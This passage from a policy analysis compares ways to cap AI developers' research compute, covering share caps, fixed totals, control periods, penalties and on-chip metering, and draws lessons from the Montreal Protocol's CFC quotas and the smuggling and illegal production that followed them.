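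The essay does not propose a number. Suppose that the limit equals what a 15% cap would allow the example developer at the start, and that its fleet quadruples each year. Its capabilities R&D, in FLOP a year, could then reach these levels:

| Rule | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (66% of compute) | 8.2×10^27 | 3.3×10^28 | 1.3×10^29 |
| Share cap of 15% | 1.9×10^27 | 7.5×10^27 | 3.0×10^28 |
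| Minimum shares that leave 5% | 6.2×10^26 | 2.5×10^27 | 1.0×10^28 |
| Fixed total | 1.9×10^27 | 1.9×10^27 | 1.9×10^27 |

The minimum shares are the strictest rule at the start, but within a year they allow more research than the fixed total.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides some evidence on how a fixed total would affect the search for better algorithms. It catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the total FLOP used to develop each one and the speed of the hardware. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the requirement doubled each year. If that trend continued, a fixed total would cover half as many of these innovations each year as the year before, while a share cap on a fleet that quadrupled each year would cover twice as many.

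Barnett nevertheless concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The study covers pretraining and the compute needed to develop individual innovations. A ceiling on a company's whole research programme also has to cover the ideas that fail, so it could be much stricter than a cap of the same size on each project. But a developer under such a ceiling would presumably start with ideas that need little compute, and the catalogue suggests that some of these are valuable.

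A fixed total could also help smaller companies catch up with the leader. A rival with a tenth of the example developer's fleet and the same division of chips uses about 8.2×10^26 FLOP a year for capabilities R&D. The fixed total would not restrict this rival until its research compute had more than doubled, so it could catch up while the leader's research compute stayed at the limit. The Substack essay counts this as a drawback for some kinds of risk. A share cap cuts both companies' research compute by the same proportion and leaves the leader ahead. The share cap is therefore better for giving one careful leader time, while the fixed total is better for limiting the most advanced research anywhere.

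The gap between what a company may do and what it could do also grows much faster under a fixed total. After two years, the example developer could multiply its research compute by about 70 if the rule lapsed, compared with 4.4 under the share cap. It would probably have bought fewer chips in the meantime, though it would still want them to serve its customers. The Substack essay points out that a larger gap makes enforcement harder, because breaking the rule is more rewarding.

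The essay proposes a limit that rises at a rate the authorities can change. If the fixed total doubled each year, the example developer could use 7.5×10^27 FLOP in the third year, a quarter of what the share cap would allow. This looks like the best design for a rule that has to last more than a year or so, because the government sets the growth rate of research compute directly and a company cannot raise it by buying chips. The drawback is that somebody has to choose and defend a number of operations, whereas a percentage sounds reasonable without much argument.

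### Limits on speed and limits on single runs

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) combines a limit on training with a limit on speed, for example 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for running it. As a first step, the US executive would ask companies to stop new training runs that might exceed the limit, and companies would have to register runs above an estimated 10^25 FLOP.

The training limit in *Keep the Future Human* covers the main training run, data preparation, fine-tuning and any other computation that contributed to the model. For a distilled model, it also includes the training of the teacher. Trials that people looked at and discarded do not count, so a developer could run any number of failed experiments without using up the allowance for the model it kept.

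Aguirre argues that a hard cap on the computation that goes into a model, together with a limit on how fast it can run, would probably prevent a runaway superintelligence. The speed limit applies only to inference. For a model that runs steadily, Aguirre takes the speed to be roughly that of the whole cluster running it. Both limits apply to each model rather than to a company as a whole. The example developer, whose average speed is 3.96×10^20 FLOP/s, could therefore divide its fleet among four models and keep each one just inside the speed limit. A regulator would also have to decide whether copies of one model in several data centres count as one system or as several.

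A ceiling on everything a company computes would be a different matter, because a limit on speed implies a limit on the total. If 10^20 FLOP/s applied to the whole company, it could perform at most

10^20 FLOP/s × 3.15×10^7 s ≈ 3.2×10^27 FLOP a year.

A company computing at 10^20 FLOP/s would need 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP if it used all its compute for that run. Under a ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s, the company could perform at most 3.2×10^26 FLOP a year, and the same run would take 3.2 years. Few developers would wait that long, since their algorithms would be out of date before the run ended. A low enough ceiling on speed therefore limits the size of runs even if the law sets no limit on run size.

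Unlike a yearly total, a ceiling on speed also restricts when a developer can use its compute. With an allowance of 3.2×10^27 FLOP a year and no ceiling on speed, the example developer could use it all in about 92 days. With the ceiling, it could not exceed the set speed, even to make up for a month in which its chips stood idle.

A law would also have to specify whether the ceiling applied to peak speed or to the speed achieved in practice. About 101,000 H100s have a combined peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s, but at 40% utilisation a company would need about 253,000 to reach that speed in practice. If a ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s applied to peak speed, the company could perform only about 1.3×10^27 FLOP a year at that utilisation, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 289 days. A peak ceiling is easier to apply because the regulator only has to count chips.

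*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements made since 2023 and found that most use the training compute of a model. These proposals do not limit speed or yearly totals. Miotti and Wasil, for example, would regulate models above 10^21 FLOP and let only a multinational institution develop those above 10^24. Under their treaty, governments would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Bilge would start regulation at 10^23 FLOP and prohibit everything above 2.5×10^25.

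The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs to 10^23. The lower limit for post-training matters because many existing models took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and a developer could improve them without a new pretraining run. Like any per-run limit, these would not reduce the example developer's total operations, because it could do 12,500 runs of 10^24 FLOP in a year.

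But MIRI would combine the limits with other controls. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals. MIRI's would gather chips into monitored facilities, require approval before training and cap the production of new chips. Operators would have to switch chips off if inspectors could not be confident about what they were doing. A developer under that much supervision could hardly split one effort into 12,500 runs. The treaty would restrict total compute through inspections and the cap on chip production, without setting a yearly figure for each developer.

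### Putting unlike chips into one unit

Analysts usually convert a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by the H100's. Nvidia's B200, for example, has a peak speed of about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so it counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents, and an hour on it counts as 2.3 H100-equivalent hours. A budget in these hours is a fixed total, like a budget in FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 1.9×10^27 FLOP is about 1.3 billion H100-equivalent hours.

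The number of H100s that a B200 counts as depends on the numerical precision used to compare them. Chips calculate faster with numbers that have fewer binary digits (bits), and developers use such numbers where the loss of accuracy does no harm. At their fastest settings for this kind of work, the H100 reaches about 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits and the B200 about 9,000 trillion at 4 bits. If the regulator compares the chips at these settings, the B200 counts as 4.5 H100s instead of 2.3.

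Precision also affects a budget that counts all operations equally. If the example developer moved all its work from 16 bits to 8, its fleet would perform about twice as many operations and use up a fixed total in half the time. The developer might go back to 16 bits to get more out of each operation, which would waste electricity. A budget in chip-hours would encourage the move to 8 bits, because the developer could double its operations without using more hours.

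Koopmanschap and Barten mention a unit that avoids part of this problem, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either 16 or 8 bits, and a B200 scores 36,000 at either 16 or 4, so the B200's score is about 2.3 times the H100's whichever of these precisions is used. A budget could likewise count an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one. That weight would still be too low for work that loses almost nothing from lower precision.

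Arithmetic speed is also a poor guide to how well a chip runs finished models, because that often depends on how fast the chip can read its memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it calculates no faster than an H100, but its larger and faster memory lets it run many models better. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same number of operations could support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If agents do much of the research, a budget that counts only operations will loosen at about that rate.

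These errors matter less under a share cap than under a fixed total. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and 100,000 B200s. If each B200 counts as 2.3 H100s, the developer has 330,000 H100-equivalents, and a 15% cap allows it 49,500 of them for research, or about 21,500 B200s. If a B200 really does as much research as 4.5 H100s, those chips do the work of about 97,000 H100s out of a true total of 550,000, which is 17.6%. The error is modest because the low ratio also understates the total. But if the developer had a fixed budget of 49,500 H100-equivalents running all year and used it on B200s, it would do almost twice as much research as the regulator intended.

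Utilisation causes a similar problem for limits on chip-hours. The Substack essay argues for limiting all the FLOP a company performs, including those in failed runs, rather than its spending or chip-hours. It says limits on those would be easier to game and uneven in their effects. With a limit on chip-hours, a company that raised its utilisation from 40% to 50% would get 25% more operations from the same budget. A share cap measured in chip-hours has a similar flaw if utilisation differs between kinds of work. If research ran at 40% utilisation and everything else at 20%, research that used 15% of the chip-hours would account for about 26% of the operations.

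Chip-hours are easier to record than operations, however, because a company already knows which job each chip was running and for how long. For a large pretraining run, it can also calculate operations from the model's size and the amount of data, at about six operations per parameter for each token. For thousands of small experiments, it would have to measure or estimate each job's utilisation. A workable compromise would be to log hours for every job, assume high utilisation by default, and accept a lower figure only for jobs where the company can show measurements.

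Dean and Larsen want every company to publish its conversion ratios along with its allocation. Publishing the ratios is probably enough for a share cap. A fixed total would be safer if the regulator set one table of ratios for all companies and changed it only at announced dates, because a company that chose its own ratios could use them to enlarge its budget.

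## Choosing the period and the rule for overruns

A fixed total needs a control period, the time over which a regulator adds up a developer's use and compares it with the budget. A calendar year is the obvious choice, and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, also sets annual limits. But if the year always starts on the same day, a developer can use one year's allowance at the end of that year and the next year's allowance immediately afterward.

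### Two budgets around New Year

Suppose the example developer may use 2×10^27 FLOP for capabilities R&D in each calendar year, slightly more than the 15% share cap would allow at the start. Its usual research capacity is 8.2×10^27 FLOP a year, so it can use up the budget in about 89 days. If it does no capabilities R&D until early October, it can use the first year's budget by 31 December and the second year's by the end of March. It will then have used 4×10^27 FLOP in six months, possibly all in one training run, and both annual reports will show it exactly on budget.

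Few companies would stop research for nine months to do this. A milder version would disrupt research much less. The developer spreads half of each year's budget over the whole year and saves the other half for the weeks around New Year. This gives it 2×10^27 FLOP for a single run in about three months.

Shorter periods reduce the problem. If the regulator divides the year into n equal periods and gives each an equal part of the budget B, any stretch of twelve months overlaps at most n + 1 periods, so the most a developer can use in that time is

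B × (n + 1)/n.

This is 4×10^27 FLOP with annual periods, 2.5×10^27 with quarterly periods and about 2.2×10^27 with monthly periods. But short periods disrupt ordinary work. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP would take the example developer 22 days at its usual research speed, but under monthly budgets it would have to spread the run over three months. As periods get shorter still, the budget becomes a limit on computing speed.

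### A rolling twelve-month window

A rolling window removes the New Year problem without slowing individual runs. Each day, the regulator checks that the developer has used no more than B over the previous 365 days. A developer that uses its whole budget between early October and the end of December can't use any more compute until the following October, when the first of those days drops out of the window. It could still train one model with 4×10^27 FLOP by pausing the run and resuming it, but this would take about fifteen months instead of six.

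But a rolling rule makes planning harder. Under a calendar rule, a research director knows that a full allowance arrives on 1 January. Under a rolling rule, the allowance for any week depends on how much compute the company used in the same week a year earlier. If a large run fails in November and the team has to repeat it, the company may have to wait most of a year for the allowance. And if the company discovers in October that it left 10^26 FLOP out of its March records, it has miscalculated its remaining allowance every day since March and may have broken the limit without knowing.

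The window could move every two weeks instead of every day. With the two-weekly disclosures that Dean and Larsen suggest, a regulator could require any 26 consecutive reports to total no more than B. At its usual research speed, the example developer could then exceed B in a 364-day stretch by at most one week's research (1.6×10^26 FLOP, or 8% of the budget). That excess seems acceptable in exchange for a rule that the company can plan around and an auditor can check with a spreadsheet.

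### Models that carry several years' budgets

Neither kind of year limits how much compute can build up in one model. If the developer uses 1.5×10^27 FLOP of its budget each year to keep training the same model, after four years it will have trained that model with 6×10^27 FLOP, three times the yearly budget.

The leak is smaller than this figure suggests, because old training loses value as methods improve. At the capped research speed estimated earlier, efficiency grows about 1.75-fold a year, so an operation from three years ago is worth about a fifth of one today. The four years of training are therefore worth about 3.1×10^27 FLOP at the latest year's efficiency, which is still twice what the developer could put into a new model by using compute at the same rate for one year. A regulator who only wants to slow research can probably accept this, but one who also worries about the largest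 model needs a separate count for each model as well.

The most thorough version counts everything in a model's history. A 2023 proposal for rules on "compute graphs", the chains of calculations that lead to a model, would have included the base model, any models that generated training data, the models behind those, and so on back to before September 2021. Developers could have avoided this accounting only by starting from random numbers or from data they could prove was older than that date. Training above a lower threshold would have required inspectors, and training above a higher one would have been illegal by default.

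A count like this cannot replace the budget, because it includes the same operations several times. If a developer trains a teacher model with 10^27 FLOP and distils five student models from it, each student's history includes the teacher's 10^27 FLOP. The five histories add up to more than 5×10^27 FLOP, although the developer performed little more than 10^27. In a budget, each operation should count once, in the period when a chip performs it.

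The milder remedy is a lifetime sublimit, such as 3×10^27 FLOP for any one model. In the example, the developer would reach it after two years and have to start a new model. The sublimit's effect depends on what counts as new. It would barely constrain the developer if the old model could be distilled into a new one whose count starts near zero. But if the new model inherits the old one's count, it is over the limit before its own training begins. If counts were always inherited and the limit stayed constant, a developer would eventually be unable to improve on its own earlier work at all. The 2023 proposal avoided this by raising both thresholds slightly every day, and lowering them when someone discovered a more efficient method.

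### How existing rules count earlier work

Under the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), fine-tuning counts toward the thresholds in the AI Act, and so does the training of any existing weights that a developer merges into the model. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick, a model that its provider trains further is always treated as the same model. A developer therefore can't reset the count by releasing each year's version under a new name.

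The European Commission counts the compute used for some discarded work. If a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten, all 100 count, because the developer needed them to find the ten. The Commission does not count failed experiments whose results the developer discards, or research that helps the model only through lessons people learn from it. It also leaves out the training of distillation teachers and reward models.

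Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for counting everything a developer spends "upstream of the final system". They point out that the widely quoted $6 million cost of DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that was one of its teachers. They credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teachers, but the final guidelines do not count them. They also object to leaving out recomputation, in which chips repeat a calculation to avoid storing its result, and discarded branches of training.

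| Compute used for | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | Budget for all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier training of the same model | Counts | Counts | Counts in the year of use |
| Rejected samples of private synthetic data | Counts | Counts | Counts in the year of use |
| Failed experiments | Does not count | Discarded branches count; basic research is a grey area | Counts in the year of use |
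| Training a distillation teacher | Does not count | Counts | Counts in the year of use |
| Recomputation | Does not count | Counts | Counts in the year of use |

For a lifetime sublimit, the approach of Casper and colleagues is safer, mainly because it includes teacher models. But it also has a gap, because it exempts resources that anyone can download. A developer could publish a half-trained model and then continue training it without counting the compute already used. To prevent this, they suggest still counting a developer's own releases from, for example, the six months before the new project began, but a developer could avoid this rule by waiting longer.

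Pistillo and Villalobos describe a middle option in which fine-tuning counts once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. The law would have to apply this percentage to all rounds of fine-tuning combined. Otherwise a developer could more than double the compute used to train a model through ten rounds of 14% each, and none of the added compute would count.

### Saving and borrowing

A developer with part of its budget left in December will want to carry it over. If the rule forbids this, the developer has a reason to use the rest on experiments it barely cares about. The EU Emissions Trading System, in which power stations, factories and airlines need one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, had a similar problem at first. Companies could not carry allowances from its 2005–2007 trial period into the next one, and there were so many that they were almost worthless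 by the end of 2007. Allowances issued since 2013 do not expire.

Unlimited saving suits carbon dioxide better than compute. A tonne emitted this year does about as much harm as a tonne emitted next year, so a climate regulator cares mostly about the long-run total, while a regulator of AI research cares about speed. If the example developer saved half of its budget for four years, it could use 6×10^27 FLOP in the fifth, which is a worse surge than the one around New Year. Saved operations can also do more when they are used later. If efficiency grows 1.75-fold a year, 2×10^26 FLOP saved for a year can do the work of 3.5×10^26 today.

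A regulator could therefore limit how much a developer may save, or reduce the saved amount each year in line with efficiency growth. The halibut fishery off Alaska limits savings by letting each quota holder carry unused quota into the next year only up to 10% of the year's total. The same limit for the example developer would be 2×10^26 FLOP, enough to cover a run that finishes a few weeks late but too little for a surge.

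A developer in a race may want results badly enough to borrow from the next year's budget, even though the operations it gives up later would have achieved more than the ones it gains now. It may also never have to give them up, because the law might lapse or another company might buy the developer. Worse, the borrowed compute might bring AI systems to the point of doing most AI research themselves, and a smaller budget the following year would then come too late.

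The emissions system allows a form of borrowing, perhaps as a by-product of its timetable. Companies get any free allowances for the current year by the end of June, three months before they have to hand over allowances for the previous year. For compute, it seems better to allow no borrowing except for small, unavoidable overruns.

### The rush before a cap begins

The AI Futures Project is concerned that companies would generate data before a pause. The same concern applies to any budget announced before it takes effect. Suppose the government gives six months' notice and the example developer moves its whole fleet to capabilities R&D for that time. It would perform 6.2×10^27 FLOP of research instead of the usual 4.1×10^27, and the extra 2.1×10^27 is slightly more than its first year's budget. The developer would lose six months of revenue from customers, so a partial shift is more likely.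 It could also do its most compute-intensive research first, without losing that revenue.

Giving no notice would prevent the rush, but a legislature that debates a law in public cannot really do this. A rolling window that included compute used before the starting date would also work, but it would be very harsh. After a normal year, the example developer would have 8.2×10^27 FLOP counted against it and would have to stop capabilities R&D for about nine months before its total fell below the budget. A fairer rule would record each developer's normal use before the announcement and deduct only the excess from its first few budgets. The regulator would need records from before the law existed, which is one reason to start reporting early.

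Later increases in the budget can cause a smaller rush of the same kind. If the budget doubles every January, developers will postpone their largest runs until then. Raising the budget a little every day, as the 2023 proposal would have done with its thresholds, removes the reason to wait.

### What an overrun should cost

The EU's emissions trading system combines a fine with repayment. Each spring, companies report their verified emissions for the previous year, and by 30 September they must hand over enough allowances to cover them. A company that falls short pays €100 for each missing tonne, adjusted for consumer price inflation since 2013, and must also make up the missing allowances the following year. Companies therefore can't emit more simply by paying the fine.

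A compute budget needs both parts too, and the fine has to be large. At an illustrative price of $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, 2×10^26 FLOP costs about $280 million. A developer willing to pay that much will not be deterred by a fine of $1 million or $3 million, the maximum penalties in New York's RAISE Act.

The halibut fishery allows for honest mistakes, since a captain can't know the exact weight of a catch before landing it. A landing may exceed the holder's remaining quota by up to 10%, and the authorities deduct the excess from the next year's quota. Anything above that is a violation. When a country badly exceeds its national quota, the EU's 2009 control regulation for fisheries deducts more than the excess, multiplying it by a factor that rises in steps up to two.

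A regulator could combine these rules by deducting overruns of up to about 5% one for one, and for larger overruns deducting double the excess and imposing a fine. If the example developer used 2.4×10^27 FLOP, its next budget would fall from 2×10^27 to 1.2×10^27. The regulator should also be able to order an immediate stop to capabilities R&D, because a deduction can't undo a discovery, whereas fish stocks can recover during a year of smaller catches.

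Any such scale depends on more precise measurements than Europe uses now. The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 2×10^27 FLOP under this rule may have used as much as 2.6×10^27, so an overrun of 5% or even 20% would fall within the permitted error. That margin is adequate for deciding whether a model is near 10^25 FLOP, but for a budget, a developer would have to count its compute from logs of chip use.

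### Finding out in time

With annual accounts, a regulator would discover most overruns long after they happened. Suppose the example developer ignores its budget from 1 January and keeps doing research at its usual speed. It passes its budget of 2×10^27 FLOP at the end of March and reaches 8.2×10^27, about four times the budget, by the end of December. If reports are due the following March, as in emissions trading, the regulator learns of the overrun a year after it began.

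If the developer reported every two weeks, the excess would be at most 3.2×10^26 FLOP, or 16% of the budget, at the end of a reporting period. If an auditor needed two more weeks to confirm the figures, the excess could reach 32%. The developer can also be warned before it reaches the limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold. A warning at 80% of the budget would give the example developer 18 days' notice at its usual research speed.

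Large runs can be anticipated. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, European developers should already estimate a model's training compute before they begin pretraining. A budget could require a developer to reserve that amount from its remaining allowance before the run starts and return whatever the run does not use.

Even with frequent reports, some figures can change later. Dean and Larsen want companies to record whether inference feeds into training. A company might serve a customer in January and decide in June to train on the conversation, which would turn exempt compute into capabilities R&D. Adding that compute to January's total could put the company over budget for a period the regulator had already closed. Counting it in the period when the company decides to use the data would be simpler.

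The reporting period can also be much shorter than the control period. If a 15% share cap applied to each two-week report, a developer could put its whole fleet on a training run for only about two days per report, or about four days in a row if the run straddled two reports. If the cap applied to the average of 26 reports, the same developer could use its whole fleet for a run of several weeks and do less research before or after it.

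### Meters inside the chips

Chips that counted their own operations would make a regulator less dependent on company logs. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory use, network traffic and power. They are meant to help engineers find faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware, the software built into the chip. They could help a regulator check a cooperative company, but a company that wanted to cheat could probably alter them.

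Stronger designs put the meter in hardware that resists tampering. One uses small security blocks spread across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Even 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another uses a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. Nobody has built a working prototype of these meters. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began now, that would happen in 2032 at the earliest.

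A meter of this kind could count all the computation behind a model, however many years it took. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe chips that attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. The next chip adds its own computation and passes the receipt on. An inspector could then follow the receipts back to the random numbers that training started from and add up the operations behind the finished model.

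To enforce the budget itself, the authority could license each chip for a certain number of operations, like credit on a prepaid phone. Once the chip had used them, it would stop or slow down severely until the authority issued another licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a firmware version could be ready within a year, but it would be fairly easy to tamper with. They also warn that a limit on each chip does not by itself limit a large project, because a developer can divide the work among more chips. The authority would therefore have to add up each holder's licences. If the example developer received 2×10^27 FLOP divided equally among a million H100s, each chip would have 2×10^21 FLOP and would use them up after 58 days of steady work.

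The chips would stop after 58 days whether they had been used for research or for answering customers' questions, because a simple counter records both in the same way. Licences therefore suit a budget that covers all compute. If only capabilities R&D counts, the developer could do that work on a separate set of about 160,000 licensed H100s, enough to use up the budget at a steady rate over a year. Someone would still have to make sure that no capabilities R&D took place on the other 840,000.

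Until such chips exist, the best independent record of use over time is cloud companies' billing records, which show how many chip-hours each customer bought and on what kind of chip. Ansari rates these records as usable now, but they do not cover chips that a developer runs in its own data centres, and no cloud company can see what its customers rent from other cloud companies.

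## Dividing a total among states: the Montreal Protocol's production and consumption quotas

A compute budget can also belong to a state, and an international limit would need a rule for how much each state receives. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set such a rule for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that industry once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The protocol gave each member country a yearly quota for CFCs, and governments later reduced the quotas to zero.

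### How the quotas worked

The original text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), measures each country against its own level in 1986. It covers five CFCs and, in a separate group, three halons, which are chemicals for fighting fires. The CFC limits had three steps, as percentages of the 1986 level:

| From | Highest yearly consumption | Highest yearly production |
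|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100% | 110% |
| July 1993 | 80% | 90% |
| July 1998 | 50% | 65% |

Countries could use the extra production only to supply developing countries or to take over output from another country's factories.

The treaty defines consumption as

consumption = production + imports − exports.

A tonne of CFCs counts toward a country's consumption when it enters the country's market, even if it then spends twenty years inside a refrigerator. Officials can therefore use records from chemical plants and ports instead of inspecting refrigerators. From 1993, a country could no longer subtract exports to non-members from its consumption, so it could not avoid its limit by shipping CFCs to them.

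Some of the chemicals do more damage than others, so the treaty gives each one an ozone-depleting potential, which is its effect per tonne compared with CFC-11. CFC-11 and CFC-12 both have a value of 1.0, CFC-113 has 0.8, and one of the halons has 10. A country multiplies its tonnes of each chemical by this value and adds up the results within each group.

Suppose a country made 16,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1986 and exported 6,000, and imported 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics. Its consumption was

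(16,000 − 6,000) × 1.0 + 5,000 × 0.8 = 14,000 weighted tonnes.

Suppose a country's baseline was 10,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113. The Protocol weights each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, so the CFC-113 counts as 4,000 tonnes and the baseline totals 14,000. When the limit falls to 50% of the baseline, the country may consume 7,000 weighted tonnes. It could halve its use of both chemicals. If its electronics industry had no substitute for CFC-113 yet, it could instead keep using all 5,000 tonnes of it and cut CFC-12 to 3,000 tonnes. It could not use spare CFC quota for halons, because the two groups have separate limits.

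In 1990 the parties moved the control period from July–June to the calendar year. According to the International Environmental Agreements Database, they covered the transition with a single eighteen-month period and a limit of 150% of the 1986 level, which is the same yearly rate. The change was harmless for CFCs, but an eighteen-month period for compute would let a state concentrate its use, as a developer could around New Year.

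### Late starters, transfers and exemptions

A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay every limit by ten years, provided it stayed below that figure. Its baseline was then its average consumption in 1995–1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower.

A baseline set in future years gives a country a reason to raise its consumption. A country of 50 million people that consumed 6,000 tonnes a year in 1995–1997 would have a baseline of 6,000 tonnes. Doubling its consumption before those years would double its baseline, though the baseline could not exceed 15,000 tonnes, or 0.3 kilograms per person. Industrial countries could not raise their baselines this way because their baseline year, 1986, was over before they signed. Some of them could, however, add the output of plants already under construction to their 1986 production.

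Countries still argue over baselines. In 2025, Armenia asked to revise its figures for 2020–2022, its baseline years for hydrofluorocarbons, which are refrigerants that the treaty now also limits. The treaty's Implementation Committee found Armenia's evidence insufficient, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*.

Countries could also transfer production quotas to one another, though at first only those that had made less than 25,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1986 could do so. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, as later amended, allows any party to transfer any part of its production quota for one or more control periods, as long as the parties' combined production stays within their combined limits. For example, two countries with quotas of 5,000 tonnes each could close one factory and make all 10,000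 tonnes at the other.

The consolidated text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) contains two important exemptions. The parties may permit some production for uses they agree are essential, as they did for years for asthma inhalers. Countries also subtract from their production totals the chemicals that a factory uses up entirely as raw material (feedstock) for other products, because these should never reach the air.

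The feedstock exemption makes illegal use of a chemical harder to notice, because large legal production continues. Countries had to stop using carbon tetrachloride as a solvent and cleaning agent by 2010, but factories may still make it as feedstock. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* used about 12,000 air samples to estimate that eastern China still emitted 7,600 tonnes a year, give or take 1,700. The study identified machinery and chemical manufacturing as possible sources, but it does not prove that anyone diverted feedstock.

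### Results and evasion

The Protocol is widely regarded as a success. According to *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations*, the amount of ozone-depleting substances in the air is slowly falling and the Antarctic ozone hole shows signs of recovery. But the same study found that China's emissions of dichloromethane, a chlorine compound that the treaty does not limit, rose from 231,000 tonnes in 2011 to 628,000 in 2019. If global dichloromethane emissions stayed at their 2019 level, the ozone hole would recover about five years later than if there were none. A compute treaty that listed particular chips would have the same weakness, because developers could move work to unlisted hardware.

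Smuggling began almost as soon as supplies tightened. The European Union ended most CFC production in 1995 and the United States in 1996, while developing countries could still make CFCs legally. The Minnesota Daily's *Government cracks down on CFC smuggling* reported that CFCs cost less than $2 a pound in India or Mexico and $13 to $20 on the American black market. Officials thought 20 million pounds, about 9,000 tonnes, had entered the United States illegally in one year. They had confiscated 1.5 million pounds in total.

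The US Department of Justice's *Miami Grand Jury Indicts Smugglers of Ozone-Depleting CFCs* (1994) announced the first known prosecution for smuggling CFCs, against two people accused of bringing in 100 tons. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, a Florida state attorney ranked CFCs second to cocaine by value among goods smuggled through Miami. *A brief history of illegal trade in ODSs and HFCs*, by the European industry body EFCTC, puts worldwide smuggling in the mid-1990s at up to 38,000 tons a year, equal to 20% of legal trade.

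The ten-year delay made this trade profitable because the same chemical was legal and cheap in one country and banned in another. National compute budgets that differed greatly in strictness would create a similar price difference, and chips are worth far more per kilogram than refrigerant.

### The unexpected CFC-11 emissions

Every party had to end CFC production by 2010, apart from exemptions. Old foam and cooling equipment still leak CFC-11, so some emissions were bound to continue but should have declined.

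Scientists can estimate emissions from atmospheric measurements alone. CFC-11 survives for a little over fifty years on average, so the atmosphere loses nearly 2% of its CFC-11 each year. Between 2014 and 2018 the concentration fell by only 0.5% a year. New emissions of roughly 69,000 tonnes a year must have replaced the rest.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, first reported that emissions had risen although countries declared almost no production. They estimated the rise at 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. After 2012, the concentration of CFC-11 had fallen only about half as fast as before. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and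 fall together with other industrial gases, which suggested a source in eastern Asia.

*Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* modelled the CFC-11 left in old equipment and found that leaks could account for emissions until about 2012, but that the increase afterwards was hard to explain without new production.

A year later, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* traced much of the global rise to eastern China. It combined frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with models of how winds carry gases. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase made up at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The stations' measurements could not show where the rest came from.

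A 2018 field investigation by the Environmental Investigation Agency also found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among Chinese foam makers, according to the agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty* reported that some companies had chosen CFC-11 because the alternatives cost more.

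China's government responded with raids and inspections. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* reported that inspectors seized 30 tonnes in two raids in August 2018 and checked 1,172 companies. China told the UNEP Ozone Secretariat (2019) that it had trained 370 enforcement officers and that ten chemical producers had set up a whistle-blower hotline with a reward fund.

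Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, back to their level before the rise, and eastern China accounted for more than half of the drop. Inspectors never found most of the illegal production, which later estimates put at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. The two raids had seized only 30 tonnes. Production was probably larger than the rise in emissions, because much of the new CFC-11 was still trapped in foam.

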